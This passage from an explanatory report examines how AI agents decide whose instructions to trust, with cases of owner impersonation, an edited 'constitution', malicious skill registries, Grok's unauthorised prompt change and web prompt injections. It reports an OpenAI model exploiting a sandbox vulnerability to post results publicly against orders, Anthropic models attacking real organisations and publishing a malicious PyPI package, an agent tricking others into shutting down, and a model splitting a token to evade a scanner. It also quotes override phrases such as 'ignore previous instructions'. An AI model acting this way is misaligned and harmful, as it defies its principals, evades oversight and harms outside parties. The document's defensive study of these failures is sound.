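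In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. To check, they asked Andy on Discord and got the reply "I am still me, your creator". An impostor in control of the account would have said the same, so the reply was almost worthless as evidence. The agents' agreement with each other didn't help, because both relied on that one account.

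The researcher then offered other proof, including a photograph. Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control", which was a fair objection. But refusing proof on those grounds would leave an owner who really had lost the account with no way to regain the agent's trust.

The trial can't show whether Doug and Mira were better than Ash at checking where instructions came from. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, but they also faced a different attack through a different channel. Any of these differences could explain the different outcomes.

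One success is enough to prove that an attacker can take control of an agent by copying its owner's display name. Shapira and colleagues didn't set out to estimate how often this would work. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

### Text that changes after an agent has accepted it

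Ash also lost control of its instructions more gradually. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. One holiday required Ash to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the text until Ash complied every time. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

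The memory record was genuine, since Ash had saved the link. But a link only identifies a location, and the text there can change. If the host had stored a hash of the version Ash first accepted, it could have detected the edits.

People who install *skills* take a similar risk. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Anyone can publish one. *SkillGate* (2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which criminals put fake productivity skills that stole passwords and other credentials in the ClawHub registry. In February 2026, researchers reported 1,184 malicious packages there, roughly a fifth of the skills listed. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing the European Union's cybersecurity service CERT-EU, reports a later compromise in which attackers used a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" to trick developers and agents into running malicious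 installation steps.

Broader searches have found much lower rates. *SKILLLITE* cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious by their behaviour, about one in 600. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found that 814 of 25,187 skills on one site looked suspicious and confirmed 21 as malicious. These rates don't contradict the earlier figures, because ClawHavoc was a flood of uploads to a single registry, and these studies counted a skill only after confirming what it did. None of the figures measures the risk to someone installing a skill, because a malicious skill that nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one.

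Registries check uploads, but mostly for harmful content. *MalSkills* (2026) used a new detector on a collection of about 150,000 skills, and two of its authors confirmed 400 of the 620 it flagged as malicious. Of those 400, 262 were in three registries that already said they had security checks. A publisher's signature wouldn't have stopped most of these skills, since criminals can sign their own work. It would help in the narrower case where somebody alters a skill that an honest publisher wrote.

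### An unapproved system prompt

All of these attackers were outsiders to the agents they misled. In May 2025, however, the misleading text was in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, that someone had changed the prompt of Grok's response bot on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, to instruct the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

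Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change to Grok circumvented its code review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier case in February, when an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved prompt change that briefly made Grok censor some sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

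Ranking its sources perfectly would not have helped Grok here, because the text came through the channel reserved for the company and the model could not determine who at the company had typed it. A perfect ranking might even have made things worse by making the model follow the change more faithfully. xAI needed to check the change before the prompt reached the model. The company promised extra controls on employees' changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review them. Publishing the prompts helps people notice a bad change but does not prevent one, and it works only if the published prompt is the one in use.

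### Genuine instructions in the wrong order

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a failure that involved no attacker. OpenAI had an internal model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the results.

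OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries cited it.

Both instructions were authentic. The contest's organisers wanted entries on GitHub, and OpenAI had implicitly accepted most of their rules by giving the model the task. But OpenAI was the principal and had also set a limit, which should take priority over the contest's general procedure. Earlier models failed to break out of the sandbox and gave up on the GitHub submission. Some of them may have ranked the two instructions just as badly, but they would have looked obedient in a record of completed actions.

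The model may also have forgotten the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't say whether forgetting caused this incident. Reynolds warns that one failure label can cover an instruction conflict, a drifting goal or a fault in the surrounding software, each of which needs a different repair.

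### A false statement from the real operator

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. After a review of 141,006 test runs, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three cases in which models broke into real organisations instead. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

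The statement would have passed every provenance check, because it came from the models' operator, through the proper channel, and nobody had altered it. But it was a factual claim, and an operator entitled to give orders can still be wrong about its own network.

The three models reacted differently to signs that the statement was false. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but decided the environment was staged, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

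In July, Anthropic thought the models had "arguably reasonably" believed they were in a simulation. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and changed its view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. During one period, the internal research model took 31 per cent of its observations, in its reasoning, as signs of the real internet. A separate copy that saw the same observations one at a time, out of context, took 66 per cent of them that way.

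Some of that gap may be reasonable, because a model that was told by its operator that the internet is fake should need more evidence to conclude that it is real than a copy that wasn't. The results for Mythos 5 are harder to excuse. When Anthropic replayed its run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

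Anthropic also replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the percentage of replays in which the model acted against the real company.

| Change | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 | 68.7 |
| Registration record showing an established business | 50.0 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
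| Note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that changed little. It had also assumed that it had permission, which both notices contradicted. The note in the user's turn worked best, but its wording was also more forceful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. The banner arrived as tool output, which is supposed to carry no authority over a model. The company was not one of the model's principals, but it could still refuse access to its own system, and a model that ignores orders in tool output should still respect such refusals.

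The original prompts didn't specify which systems were within the exercise. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. The last row of the table makes this plausible.

### Planted instructions on the web

Individual incidents are poor evidence of how many planted instructions an ordinary assistant will meet. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection. In 1.2 billion URLs, they found 12,075 real attempts on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

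They added 3,312 more from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted the whole set by purpose. Some instructions had more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions found | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return a long list of random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
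| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Site operators wrote about 81 per cent of the instructions in Common Crawl. Contributors such as people posting job advertisements wrote most of the rest, and comments and other user posts accounted for under 2 per cent. A site's security certificate would therefore usually identify the right author. Even when an assistant can identify a website, the site has no authority over it, so the assistant should decline a website's instruction to return random numbers. A request not to train on a page is different because it indicates how the owner wants their own material used.

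Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing such instructions. Smaller models complied up to 8 per cent of the time when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure, which helps a model recognise, for example, that text came from a hidden comment. These were mostly crude attacks copied from a few templates, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an attacker who studies one firm's assistant would succeed.

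Google searched the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It used Gemini to sort the matches and people to check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, experiments and attempts to promote a business. It saw few attempts to steal data, and those were simple. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

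Searches for known phrases also miss planted text that contains no command, such as "Our bank account has changed," which would match nothing on either list. Common Crawl also doesn't contain private email, where the bookkeeper's assistant would encounter most strangers. Evidence about attacks on companies comes largely from firms that sell protection. IT Brief New Zealand reports that one of them, Proofpoint, found prompt-injection tools for sale on criminal forums from about $150 a month. Proofpoint also said that attackers still rely heavily on deceiving people because it still works. The second finding is more persuasive because it does less to promote Proofpoint's products, but neither is a count of actual attacks.

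### Which checks are in use

Companies that run agents at scale don't present any source check as sufficient. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

Many of the safeguards that developers added or tested after the 2026 incidents examine what an agent is doing, not who asked for it. OpenAI built a monitor that reads a model's whole run and can pause the session and alert the user. It did so partly because the model in an earlier run had split an access token in two to get it past a scanner that checked single actions. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because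 it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The operator's false statement had misled the model, and the model's reasoning in effect passed the error on to the monitor.

Monitors like these can stop an obviously harmful action no matter who requested it, but they would probably miss a payment that looks routine, such as the one to the printing company's supposed new account.

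Checks of the source seem to be less common. In the survey of 30 deployed agents mentioned earlier, only one signed its requests. NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues report that its priorities include agent identity and authorisation. They doubt that current agents could support such standards, because a model can't reliably authenticate instructions. That is a good argument against leaving the check to the model, but a weaker one against putting it in the host. The host could have compared the ID of the second "Chris" with the real owner's before Ash deleted anything.
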